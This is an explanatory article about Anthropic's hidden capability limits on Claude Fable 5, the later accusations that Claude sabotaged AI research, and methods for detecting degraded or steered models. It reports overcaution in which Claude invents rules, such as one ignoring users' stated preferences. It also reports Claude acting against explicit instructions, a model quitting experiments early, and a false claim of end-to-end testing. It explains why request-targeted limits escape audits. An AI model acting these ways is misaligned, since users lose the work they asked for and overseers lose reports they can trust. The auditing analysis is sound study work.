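On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms. A few vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, and the public got Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights but more safeguards. Classifiers, programs that sort requests by subject, checked for questions about cyber security, biology and chemistry. When one flagged a request, Fable passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user.

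Anthropic treated requests for help with building frontier language models differently. Ready drew attention to a passage in the 319-page system card, the document in which Anthropic reports a model's tests and risks. In it, the company announced measures to "limit Claude's effectiveness" when users asked about, for example, the pipelines for a model's main training, systems that spread training over many computers, or AI chip design. Fable would still answer, but the answers would be weaker and users would not be told.

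EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* lists the methods: changing the prompt, adding steering vectors, and fine-tuning only a small part of the model. These were meant to reduce accuracy, whereas the loss of accuracy in the laboratory experiments on steering was a side effect.

Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have applied to 30% or more of their requests. Companies that train large models probably send much more than average, which would lower that share, but a team working on training systems could still have run into the limits every day.

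Objections spread within hours, as Goldman (2026) recounts in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. By the next day Anthropic had apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguards visible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, describes the new arrangement. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests go to Opus 4.8 and the user gets a notice. In the API, which programmers use to build Claude into their own software, a flagged request returns a refusal with a reason unless the programmer has set up a fallback.

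Outsiders had little time to test either version. A US export-control directive led to the suspension of both models on 12 June, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

### The arguments for and against hiding a limit

Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without matching safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but that would not stop the companies most willing to break the terms.

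Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation for hiding the limit. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can cover a narrower set of requests, which means fewer false positives (harmless requests that the safeguard treats as dangerous). Anthropic chose hidden limits so that it could release the model quickly.

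Someone trying to get past a visible safeguard can reword a request until the notice stops appearing, and each attempt gives a clear result. To allow for this, the developer must also block many harmless requests that resemble the dangerous ones. With a hidden limit, the same person must judge from the quality of the answers. If the limit cuts the success rate on a coding task from 80% to 60%, it takes roughly 80 attempts with each wording to tell the two rates apart reliably.

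However, an honest user needs the same 80 attempts. A rival laboratory that has read the system card can afford hundreds of test runs, but a graduate student can't. Hiding the limit may therefore have been more effective against small users than against the wealthy competitors it was aimed at.

According to Goldman, critics most often complained that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who try to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, worried about medical projects that use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic responded to his concern by saying that its classifiers had a narrow target and should not affect most AI research.

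Some critics accepted the restriction itself. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published on Interconnects, the researcher Nathan Lambert considers the visible filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and singles out the hidden one as damaging. Willison, however, wanted the company to drop this kind of restriction entirely.

Safety interventions can harm users in practice because users can't tell an answer limited by an intervention from an ordinary failure. Suppose a programmer asks why a training run on 64 chips keeps stalling, and the suggested fix doesn't work. She might conclude that the problem is hard, that she described it badly, or that her experiment was a bad idea. If she knew that an intervention had limited the answer, she would try another model.

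The model also made confident mistakes when it wasn't limited, which would have made a limit harder to recognise. Experts who tested an early version of Mythos 5 on chemistry told Anthropic that it presented derived quantities with the same confidence whether it had sourced, interpolated or invented them. In a sample of coding sessions with Mythos 5, about 1.4% took on a negative tone, and confident errors or false claims caused 11.6% of those. That is 0.16% of the sampled sessions, about five times the 0.03% of traffic that the limits affected. The comparison is rough because sessions and traffic are different units, but for most people who got a confidently wrong answer in those two days, the limits were probably not the cause.

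### Apparent distress as a substitute for accuracy

Section 7.6 of the revised system card, on model welfare, describes how the hidden limits affected the model during development. Early prototypes of the limits caused repeated reasoning failures in deployed copies of Mythos 5, along with what Anthropic calls apparent distress. The company compares this to "answer thrashing", in which a model keeps switching between answers. It then tracked apparent distress using outward signs and probes of the model's internal activations. The model showed no more apparent distress with the launched version of the limits than without them.

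A lack of apparent distress is weak evidence of accuracy. Anthropic's engineers may have removed the reasoning failures and left a mild limit. They may also have smoothed the weakening, so that the model gave worse answers without visible reasoning failures. In that case, the prototypes and the launched version would match two stages in the hypothesis about rising strength, with the prototypes visibly broken and the launched version fluent but less accurate.

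The limits were meant to reduce effectiveness, so if they worked at all, some loss of quality must have remained. Section 7.6 doesn't give its size, and no measurement seems to have been published. Anthropic could still measure the loss if it kept the withdrawn version. It would need to score the same training-system tasks with the limits on and off, and ask engineers to guess which answers came from the limited model.

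### The price of telling the user

There is better evidence on the cost of a visible fallback, because Anthropic tested the same model with and without Fable's safeguards. Mythos 5 shows what the model can do without them, and Opus 4.8 is the model that takes over:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software repairs) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
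| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |

The safeguards lowered scores by half a point or less on three of the four tests. On the fourth, Terminal-Bench, Fable scored 3.7 points lower than Mythos. Anthropic ran each of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks five times. A safeguard fired in 20.9% of Fable's trials, or about 93 of 445, and Opus 4.8 finished those trials.

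If the other trials went as well for Fable as for Mythos, the trials with a fallback scored nearly 18 points below what Mythos would have scored, compared with an average gap of only 5.3 points between Mythos and Opus. Chance may explain part of the difference, because scores from 445 trials have a margin of error of a few points. Mythos's lead may also be larger on tasks that trigger a safeguard. Finally, a model may do worse when it takes over another model's half-finished work. That would matter to users, because the notice identifies which model answered but doesn't include a warning about the handover.

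Refusing those requests outright would have lowered Fable's total score far more. If the 93 trials had scored zero and the rest had averaged 88%, the total would have been about 70%. Programmers who use the API without setting up a fallback face this kind of loss.

These figures cover all of Fable's safeguards, including those for cyber security, so they don't isolate the effect of the limit on AI development. The tests may also differ from ordinary use. Interconnects quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. But the stronger model was unavailable for some work. Anthropic gave no Fable score for ProgramBench, a test in which the model rebuilds a program from its compiled form, because the cyber security classifiers block that kind of task.

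False positives also occurred. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls the range of biology questions that triggered a fallback "sometimes comically" broad. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a review of a later Claude model, lists frequent fallbacks and refusals on harmless science questions among the complaints about Fable. When Anthropic made its limits on AI development visible, it warned that users might see more false positives.

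Whether that trade-off was worthwhile depends on how much time a hidden limit wastes. Suppose that, out of every million requests, a hidden limit affects 300, including 30 harmless ones, and a visible safeguard affects 3,000, including 2,730 harmless ones. If each visible false positive wastes two minutes of the user's time, the total is 91 hours. The hidden limit wastes more if each of its 30 false positives takes up just over three hours, and a failed training run can easily take longer. These numbers are invented, but they show how a safeguard with fewer false positives can still waste more of users' time.

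| Response to a flagged request | What the user sees | What a harmless user loses | What someone probing the limit learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A refusal, perhaps with a reason | The whole answer | Whether this wording triggers it |
| Visible fallback | An answer and a notice | The difference between two models | Whether this wording triggers it |
| Hidden limit | An ordinary-looking answer | An unknown amount of accuracy, and time | Little from any single answer |

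Whether users can see a fallback also depends on the software they use. Anthropic's API records the fallback in the data it returns, and the developer decides whether to show it. A doctor at a clinic that uses Claude through another company's app might never see the notice, even though the app's developer could.

### The accusations of November 2026

Anthropic limited a later version of Fable in a different way. *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises what Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), says about AI research. During training, Anthropic held back progress in the skills that could speed up AI development most directly. As a result, Fable 5.2 is only about as good as Claude Opus 5.5 at optimising kernels (low-level programs that run on AI chips) and improving the design of language models. Anthropic says that ordinary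 machine-learning research and programming are unaffected, and that nothing alters these abilities while the model runs. For a few narrow subjects, the system also visibly falls back to Opus 5.

This limit is partly hidden. Anthropic disclosed it at launch, but a user who asks for a faster kernel gets no notice with the answer. Unlike the June limits, it doesn't depend on a classifier's judgment of each request, and users can compare the result with a named model. The claim that other research is unaffected is worth checking, because Su and colleagues found that unlearning also affected unrelated subjects, and other training meant to weaken particular skills might do the same.

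On 24 November Pietro Schirano, a startup founder, wrote on X that Claude models would "try to sabotage the work at every stage" if people used them for AI research. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers' AI projects* (2026) reports that the post received nearly 3 million views. Schirano had built an add-on called DoNotSabotage, which sends work meant for Claude to a model from OpenAI or Google.

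Three days later a developer known as Astropulse published a comparison of two image models trained on his own art. The one built with Claude looked worse after 24,000 training steps than the one built with Google's Gemini Neon did after 4,000. He then had Gemini Neon audit his other projects. It reported that Claude had damaged all of them, and he said that removing Claude's changes made the software run 1.6 times as fast.

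*刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究”* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that an audit of Astropulse's code found that Claude had frozen the part of the model that responds to text, although he had told it not to. Claude also hadn't stored the processed captions for reuse as instructed, so the program recomputed them at every step. The code also repeated one stage of the training calculation four to six times per step.

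Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper.AI, accused Claude of secretly adding rules to his company's attraction model so that it ignored users' stated preferences about skin colour, and of spoiling another model that estimated IQ.

Edwin Arbus, of Anthropic's communications team, replied on 28 November that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work," according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026). He called the hidden limits of June a mistake. He said that Anthropic no longer degraded answers about AI research while serving them, and that the limit in Fable 5.2 affected ability without silently sabotaging anyone's work.

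Arbus attributed many of the reports to "overcaution", in which Claude makes up rules for itself during a long task and then follows them too rigidly. He said this also happened outside machine learning, in Anthropic's own work, and with Opus 5.5, which hadn't had the training that limited Fable 5.2. He advised users to have Claude list the rules it had made and delete the unnecessary ones.

The June episode made all this harder to sort out. Arbus said that screenshots of the outdated system card were adding to the anger, and on 27 November EconoTimes was still describing the withdrawn policy as if it were in force. Once a company has admitted to secretly weakening answers, its customers have a reason to suspect the same cause behind any bad answer, and a count of false positives doesn't measure that suspicion.

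### What a comparison can establish

Astropulse's comparison may well have exposed bad code, but it doesn't show what caused the poor images. He compared two complete projects, which could have differed in many settings besides the faults he found. The step counts alone aren't comparable, since one program might process 8 images per step and another 64. Two of the three reported faults, the recomputed captions and the repeated calculation, would mainly slow training. The third, freezing the part of the model that responds to text, is a likelier cause of the poor images.

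The audit had no control either. A model asked to look for damage will probably find something to criticise in most large projects. Astropulse could have asked Claude to audit code by Gemini Neon, or given both models code without saying who wrote it. Removing inefficient code may well have produced the speed-up, but developers get similar improvements when they clean up one another's work.

At least four causes could produce faults like these, and each would leave other traces:

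| Possible cause | What else one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | Similar faults in other kinds of code and from other companies' models |
| Overcaution | A self-made rule in the record of a long task, including tasks done by Opus 5.5 |
| The training limit in Fable 5.2 | Results close to those of Opus 5.5 on kernels and model design, however the user words the request |
| A hidden limit while the model runs | Better results when the same task avoids whatever triggers the limit |

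Kozloski's account fits overcaution best. A matchmaking model has little to do with frontier AI development, but an overcautious model might invent an unrequested rule about skin colour. If so, Anthropic's explanation doesn't help him much, since his product still didn't do what its users had asked. Code that recomputes the same captions thousands of times looks more like an ordinary mistake than overcaution. Cornelißen notes that Hacker News commenters had seen both Claude and OpenAI's Codex make clumsy choices outside well-documented areas. He adds that Anthropic can't rule out that the training limit affects work that users consider ordinary machine learning.

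Xinya Du, a professor at the University of Texas at Dallas, ran a better-designed test. He gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the same kind of task with and without a statement that the code would train a new model and that no human would review it. At first, the statement seemed to make Claude take 42% longer and produce 25% fewer kernels that ran faster than PyTorch, a standard software library. Another researcher then pointed out that Du had overlooked a 1,200-second time limit, which could have made Claude's work look worse only because it was slower. In a larger test with 36 tasks, the gap in quality shrank to 7% and was no longer statistically significant. Claude also wrote about a quarter more code and ran more commands when given the statement.

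The larger test is evidence against Claude putting in less effort when it expects no review, though a test of 36 tasks could miss a true difference of a few percent. The test can't rule out a limit that Anthropic applies to all such work, because that limit would lower the results on both sides of the comparison equally. Anthropic says kernel writing is one of the areas it limited in Fable 5.2.

In Anthropic's own tests, its models behaved in ways that a suspicious user could mistake for sabotage. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports, citing the system card for the new models, that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. A run that stops early is easier to notice than a subtly wrong one. The June card includes a case that would be much harder to spot, in which Claude said it had tested work from end to end when it hadn't.

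### Why a model's confession proves little

Several accusers also relied on Claude's answers when they challenged it. Deccan Chronicle reports Schirano's claim that Claude would admit to a mistake but not explain it. Drew Breunig, founder of Cmpnd, replied that such questioning proves nothing, because a model will almost always apologize after a long and disappointing conversation, even if its original choice was good.

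If he is right, a confession is weak evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Claude sabotaged a project, and that it would confess 95% of the time if it had and 90% of the time if it hadn't. A confession would then raise the chance of sabotage from 10% to only 10.5%. A denial would likewise be weak evidence if the model also tended to deny things when the user seemed to want a denial.

When a steering vector imposes a hidden limit, it adds no words to the conversation, so a model asked about the limit would mostly have to guess. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was unusually sceptical of its reports about its own states and repeatedly asked the researchers to check them against internal evidence.

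The company's denial is stronger evidence than the model's contrary statement, because Anthropic knows how it trained the model and can examine its servers. But it also has an obvious interest in the answer. Arbus asked affected users to send their session IDs, which would let the company check individual cases. As of 28 November, Cornelißen knew of no reproducible independent investigation.

### Faults with no safety purpose

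Companies also lower the quality of answers by accident. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by Anthropic in September 2025, describes faults in the systems that run its models. One fault, which began on 5 August, sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August made the fault worse, and it affected 16% of those requests in the worst hour. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September.

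The other two faults began in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, which users could easily see, and Anthropic reversed the change responsible on 2 September. The other sometimes removed the most probable next token from the list of candidates, even though the model had scored the tokens correctly. Answers damaged this way could still read normally.

Anthropic said its usual tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Early complaints had also looked like normal variation in user reports. The three faults overlapped and affected different servers at different rates, so some users saw a clear decline while others saw none.

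Goldman mentions another wave of complaints in early 2026, when developers said Claude Code had got worse after Anthropic quietly changed it. To users, a change to the tool around a model can look the same as a change to the model, and neither has to involve a safety measure.

Nobody had to investigate the hidden limits of June, because Anthropic had described them in a public document before anyone complained. Even engineers with full access to the servers took weeks to identify the faults of 2025. Arbus answered the November accusations four days after Schirano's first post. Four days is long enough for a company to establish what it trained a model to do, but it may be too short to rule out an unintended fault.

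## How to detect that an intervention has damaged a model

How easily someone can detect damage depends on what they can compare. A developer usually has the model from before and after the intervention, with access to the internals of both. A company that uses the model through an API sees only its outputs, and a person using a chat app may have only a single answer to go on.

### Paired tests

The most direct way for a developer to check for damage is to ask the original and altered models the same questions, then count how many answers change from right to wrong and how many change from wrong to right.

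Chance alone produces some difference between the two counts. If the intervention did no net harm, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. The measured drop in accuracy would then typically vary around zero by √(f ÷ n), where n is the number of questions and f is the share of answers that flipped. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, 60 answers got worse and 50 got better. The measured drop is 1 point, and the chance variation is √(0.11 ÷ 1,000), or 1.05 points. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 1, so the developer can't tell whether the model got worse.

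Suppose the unaltered model is right 85% of the time and the developer wants to detect a drop of one point. By convention, the test should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time and catch a real drop 80% of the time. Keeping false alarms to 5% means ignoring any difference smaller than 1.96 times the chance variation. To clear that bar in 80% of tests, the true drop d must be larger still by 0.84 times the chance variation, which makes 2.8 times in all:

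d = 2.8 × √(f ÷ n), and therefore n = 7.84 × f ÷ d²

If 11% of answers flip, the developer needs 7.84 × 0.11 ÷ 0.01², or about 8,600 questions. If each version answers a different set of questions, differences in difficulty between the sets add noise, and the test needs

n = 7.84 × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.84 × 0.16) ÷ 0.01²

or about 20,500 questions for each version. The same formula gives the smallest drop that a paired test of a given size would catch 80% of the time:

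| Questions | 11% of answers flip | 4% of answers flip |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 8.3 points | 5.0 points |
| 300 | 5.4 points | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 2.9 points | 1.8 points |
| 8,600 | 1.0 point | 0.6 points |

Few specialist fields have 8,600 questions with reliable answers, but 300 questions would still produce about 33 flips at the higher rate. An expert can read those 33 pairs of answers in an afternoon and judge whether the new errors sound confident, which accuracy figures don't measure.

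Some changed answers come from harmless numerical differences, so the developer also needs a baseline rate of changed answers. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, an 8-bit copy of a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, chose a different option from the 16-bit original on 5.0% of questions, with almost no change in accuracy. A 6-bit copy differed from the 8-bit copy on 15.8% of questions and scored slightly higher than it.

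### Comparing probabilities

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the altered model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's. At each position in a text, it is

KL = sum over all tokens of P × log(P ÷ Q)

where P is the original model's probability for a token and Q is the altered model's. In the earlier three-token example, where quantization changed 50%, 40% and 10% to 45%, 46% and 9%, the divergence is 0.007. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The calculation needs no answer key, so a developer can run it on any text, including real requests from users.

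Developers usually average KL divergence over a whole text, which can hide a large change at one token. In the invented anthrax case, unlearning cut the probability of the right answer, 60 days, from 80% to 30% and raised the probability of "10 days" from 15% to 65%. The divergence at that token is 0.56. If nothing else changes in a 200-token answer, the average is 0.003, far below the 0.108 that Felicio found for a typical 4-bit copy made by plain rounding.

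The same error is even harder to detect from perplexity. If the correct answer had a perplexity of 10 under the original model, its perplexity under the altered model would be 10.05. A developer can partly get around this by sorting the tokens by divergence and reading the passages with the highest values. Some of those will contain only harmless changes of wording, and only a person or an answer key can distinguish these from a wrong dose.

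### Subjects and strengths

An average score across subjects can also hide damage, as MMLU scores did for several of the unlearned models that Wei and colleagues tested. Developers therefore need separate results for each field where people will use the model, preferably from questions that resemble real requests.

The same applies to calibration, but small groups make ECE misleading. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 50 answers at 80% confidence. By chance, the share it gets right will typically differ from 80% by 4 or 5 percentage points, so a subject with 200 questions in four such groups would show an ECE of 4 or 5 points even though the model is perfectly calibrated. Comparing the ECE of both versions on the same questions removes some of this noise.

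Recalibration helps, but a method that works on one model may not work as well on another. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, a simple correction fitted on half of the questions cut the 0.6-billion-parameter model's expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half from 0.181 to 0.032. The same kind of correction left a 1.7-billion-parameter model with an ECE of 0.073.

For steering, the developer can also raise the strength in steps, from zero until the text visibly breaks down. At each step, the model answers the same questions, and the developer scores correctness and coherence separately. If accuracy falls at a strength of 3 and coherence holds until 6, a user would get fluent wrong answers at strengths between 3 and 6. The expense of running and scoring these tests limits how finely anyone can do this. With 300 questions per step, and 11% of answers changing between right and wrong compared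 with the unsteered model, the developer would reliably detect only drops of more than 5 points. A smaller loss could begin several steps earlier and be missed.

### Forecasting the side effects of steering

Testing every behaviour after every change takes a lot of compute, so in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (August 2026) tried to predict side effects before anyone steers the model. They first measured the real effects of steering in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, they built steering vectors for 67 behaviours, such as concision and initiative, and kept the 47 to 52 that reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. They then found the widest range of strengths that didn't visibly degrade the text, and steered at five strengths within it. A judge model scored about 128,000 answers per model, rating each from 1 to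 4 on all 67 behaviours.

Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. The side effects grew roughly in proportion to steering strength, so the tests showed little evidence of a safe range in which steering changes only its target.

The angle between two steering vectors predicts side effects poorly, though developers often check it on the assumption that similar vectors have similar effects. Such measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. They are limited because the angle is the same whichever vector is applied, while the side effects often depend on which one is used. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

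The forecast uses 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers from the unsteered model. Ong and colleagues recorded the model's activations at the layer where they would add the vector and at a layer four or five steps later. From these recordings they learned a matrix W, which predicts the later activation from the earlier one. They also trained a probe r for each behaviour, a simple formula that estimates the judge's score from the later activation. The forecast effect of a vector v on that behaviour is

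effect = (Wv) · r

Suppose v is (1, 0) and the probe for a second behaviour is (0.2, 0.9). Their dot product is 0.2, which suggests that the behaviour will increase slightly. If the layers in between turn v into (0.5, −0.8), the dot product becomes 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.62, and the forecast is that the behaviour will decrease.

Among the tenth of effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was much worse at ranking the affected behaviours. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured ranking, while two halves of the measurements agreed with each other at 0.79 to 0.91. Knowing which behaviours usually react to steering was a better guide to the size of an effect than the method's forecast.

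A developer could use the method to decide what to test first, much as the forecasts by Su and colleagues could guide tests after unlearning, but it can't replace the tests. The 67 behaviours describe how a model responds, and a forecast that the model will hedge less doesn't show whether it will also be wrong more often. Another limitation is that the scores come from a judge model, and human raters reproduced its ordering on only 4 of the 15 behaviours they checked.

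### Watching a model from outside

A customer who rents a model can run a fixed set of questions every day. This is simple and measures accuracy directly, but with 200 questions, if 11% of the answers switch between right and wrong, it would reliably catch only accuracy drops of more than 6 percentage points. It also costs money. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that DailyBench, a public monitor that tested five models four times a day, closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

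Other methods look for any change in the outputs instead of a fall in accuracy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect about ten completions for each of 20 to 25 prompts from a trusted copy of the model and from the service. They then count how many tokens match, position by position, in pairs of completions:

difference = matches within the trusted set + matches within the service's set − 2 × matches between the sets

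One test measures how much two sets of completions differ by counting the tokens they share. If two completions from the same set share 20 tokens on average and two from different sets share 17, the difference is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. The test then shuffles the completions between the sets many times and recalculates the difference to check whether chance could produce a 6. In simulations, it detected quantization or watermarking in a median of 77.4% of attempts. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services for Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the version Meta had released.

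Tests like this can pick up harmless differences. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that this one flagged a service every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. Their own test takes one answer per prompt from the service and ranks it among 100 answers from a trusted copy of the model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The test detected 4-bit versions fairly well but missed 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral almost completely.

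In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) designed a test to be unaffected by differences in instructions and settings. They ask for numerical facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where the model gives the same answer every time, right or wrong, but other models often answer differently. The test caught all 155 substitutions of a different model at the same or a lower price level, with no false alarms in 16 checks of the genuine model. In 30 cases with varied instructions and settings, the test by Gao and colleagues raised 29 false alarms and the *KBF* test raised none.

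Fang and colleagues then checked 28 services that resell access to other firms' models, and flagged 7. One reseller's version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered 47.9% of the questions differently from the genuine model, whereas the genuine model changed only 4.3% of its answers when asked again. A mismatch that large is strong evidence of a different or heavily altered model, but the test can't identify the cause.

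The cheapest method uses token probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary a little between requests, so the method compares averages. It detected even a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues and $332 for 100 algebra questions. Chauvin and colleagues followed 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. The paper names four providers that were contacted about earlier suspected changes, of which two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

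Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the services they could reach through the gateway OpenRouter returned these probabilities. The method is also so sensitive that new hardware, a better model or a badly damaged one can set off an alarm, so an alarm is best used as a signal to run an accuracy test.

### Why limits on a few requests escape

All these methods work best when the change affects every request. Zhu and colleagues describe the alternative with a formula:

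answers served = (1 − q) × original model + q × altered model

Here q is the chance that a given request goes to the altered model, and it can depend on the request. If a limit applies only to questions about training language models, q is close to 1 for those questions and 0 for everything else. Hourly checks that send only the letter "x" would never detect such a limit.

Randomly sampling ordinary requests does little better. Anthropic expected its hidden limits of June 2026 to affect about 0.03% of traffic. An audit of 250 typical requests would have had a 7% chance of including at least one affected request, and an auditor would have needed about 10,000 for a 95% chance. Overall accuracy is an even less sensitive measure. If the limits had cut accuracy on the affected requests by 50 percentage points, overall accuracy would have fallen by 0.015 points. Detecting that drop would take about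 89 million answers from each version, by the formula for separate samples.

Fang and colleagues simulated resellers that send a random share of requests to another model. Their method detected the change 95% of the time only when that share reached 15% to 55%, depending on the models. They warn that their estimates can fail if a reseller chooses which requests to send to the other model based on their content.

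An auditor who suspects damage in a particular subject can draw every test prompt from that subject, which raises the share of affected prompts from almost zero to a detectable level. But the auditor also needs a trusted version of the model for comparison, and only the company has one if the model is closed. *Model Equality Testing* suggests comparing against the same service's earlier outputs instead, which works only if someone saved them before the change.

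*DiFR* (2025) describes a stricter check in which the company and the auditor share the random seed used to pick each token. The trusted model should then produce almost exactly the same text, so the auditor could check the specific request that a user suspects. This requires the company's cooperation and an auditor with access to the unaltered model. A visible fallback makes most of this checking unnecessary.

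### When the user has one answer

A user can sometimes detect the damage by asking the same question in several new conversations and comparing the answers. In the anthrax case, the altered model gives "10 days" 65% of the time. If the doctor asks five times, all five answers will be "10 days" only 12% of the time, so she will usually see that the answers differ and look up the correct one. If she takes the majority answer instead, she will get "10 days" 76% of the time. Repetition also fails when the damage is more thorough. A model that gives "10 days" 95% of the time will give it five times in a row in 77% of cases.

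People who run models on their own computers often have more than one compressed copy. *One Model, Two Precisions*, published in November 2026, tested whether disagreement between two copies reveals errors. An 8-bit copy of a small Qwen model answered multiple-choice questions, and a second copy with fewer bits gave its own probability for the chosen answer. A low probability served as the warning. The table gives each signal's AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones (0.5 is chance):

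| Warning signal | 0.6-billion model | 1.7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| The 8-bit copy's own uncertainty | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Probability from a 6-bit copy | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Probability from the 8-bit copy with the options in a different order | 0.732 | 0.809 |

The second copy added almost no information beyond the first copy's uncertainty. The two signals were closely correlated on the smaller model, which makes sense because both copies have nearly the same weights. Copies with random noise added did about as well as rounded ones. A 3-bit copy was misleading on one measure of disagreement, because it was so badly damaged that it disagreed most when the 8-bit copy was confident.

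Changing the order of the options worked better. If a user kept only the answers to the half of the questions with the weakest warnings, the smaller model's accuracy would be 66.2% with this signal and 62.3% with the model's own uncertainty. Reordering the options takes one extra run and needs no second copy of the model. The models were tiny, their quantization was simulated, and most of their errors existed before compression, so the study doesn't show how well either signal finds errors that an intervention caused.

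A model from a different company is a better second opinion, but its errors aren't fully independent either. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they are right 94% of the time when they agree. If the second model also makes half of the first one's errors, the figure falls to 88%. Shared errors are a practical concern because models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

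Checking the answer against a source or a test is the only one of these methods that doesn't depend on a language model. It takes the most time, so it makes sense to check only the details that would change a decision, such as a dose, a date or a quotation. The doctor needs to look up only the length of the treatment. If a model writes both the code and its tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both, so at least some of the tests should come from elsewhere.

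### Can a model report that someone is steering it?

A convenient test would be to ask the model whether it has been altered. Researchers have tried this by adding a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to a model's activations and asking the model whether anything is unusual. The hit rate is the share of trials with the vector in which the model reports a change, and the false-alarm rate is the share of trials without it in which the model reports one.

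Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In one example, the model reported the change before it had written anything that could have given the concept away. Later experiments with other models gave very different rates:

| Experiment | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
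|---|---|---|
| *Latent Introspection* (2026), without an explanation in the prompt | 0.3% | about 0.2% |
| The same, with an explanation of how a model could notice | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | 0% |
| *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), most models at the strongest noise | 95.9% or more | up to 12.6% |

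The low false-alarm rates make a "yes" fairly strong evidence. But steering can make a model say "yes" to anything, so *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) also includes questions whose correct answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, steering didn't increase "yes" answers to questions of this kind.

When a model is asked whether it is being steered, a "no" is much weaker evidence than a "yes". Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company is steering a model, and the model would notice 20% of the time with no false alarms. A denial lowers the chance of steering only to about 8%. *Latent Introspection* found models that denied the change when asked, although their internal activations showed clear signs of having registered it.

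Models also often misidentify what has changed. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open models could notice a change without reliably identifying it, and tended to guess common concrete words such as "apple". Qwen3-VL-8B noticed 61% of the added concepts but named only 3.3% of them. If a user asked such a model whether it had a hidden limit, it might correctly say "yes" and then invent a description.

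In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added a steering vector to one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one, rather than asking a yes-or-no question. Guessing would be right 11% of the time. The model was right 89.6% of the time when the vector was added at the first layer, but only 37.7% at the seventh. A simple external classifier that read the model's activations was right 99.1% of the time with the first-layer vector. The vectors were four times as long as a typical activation, which is much stronger than most useful steering.

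None of these experiments used a vector designed to lower accuracy without anyone noticing. They also all involved steering, whereas a quantized model or one trained to forget has no unsteered state to compare itself with.

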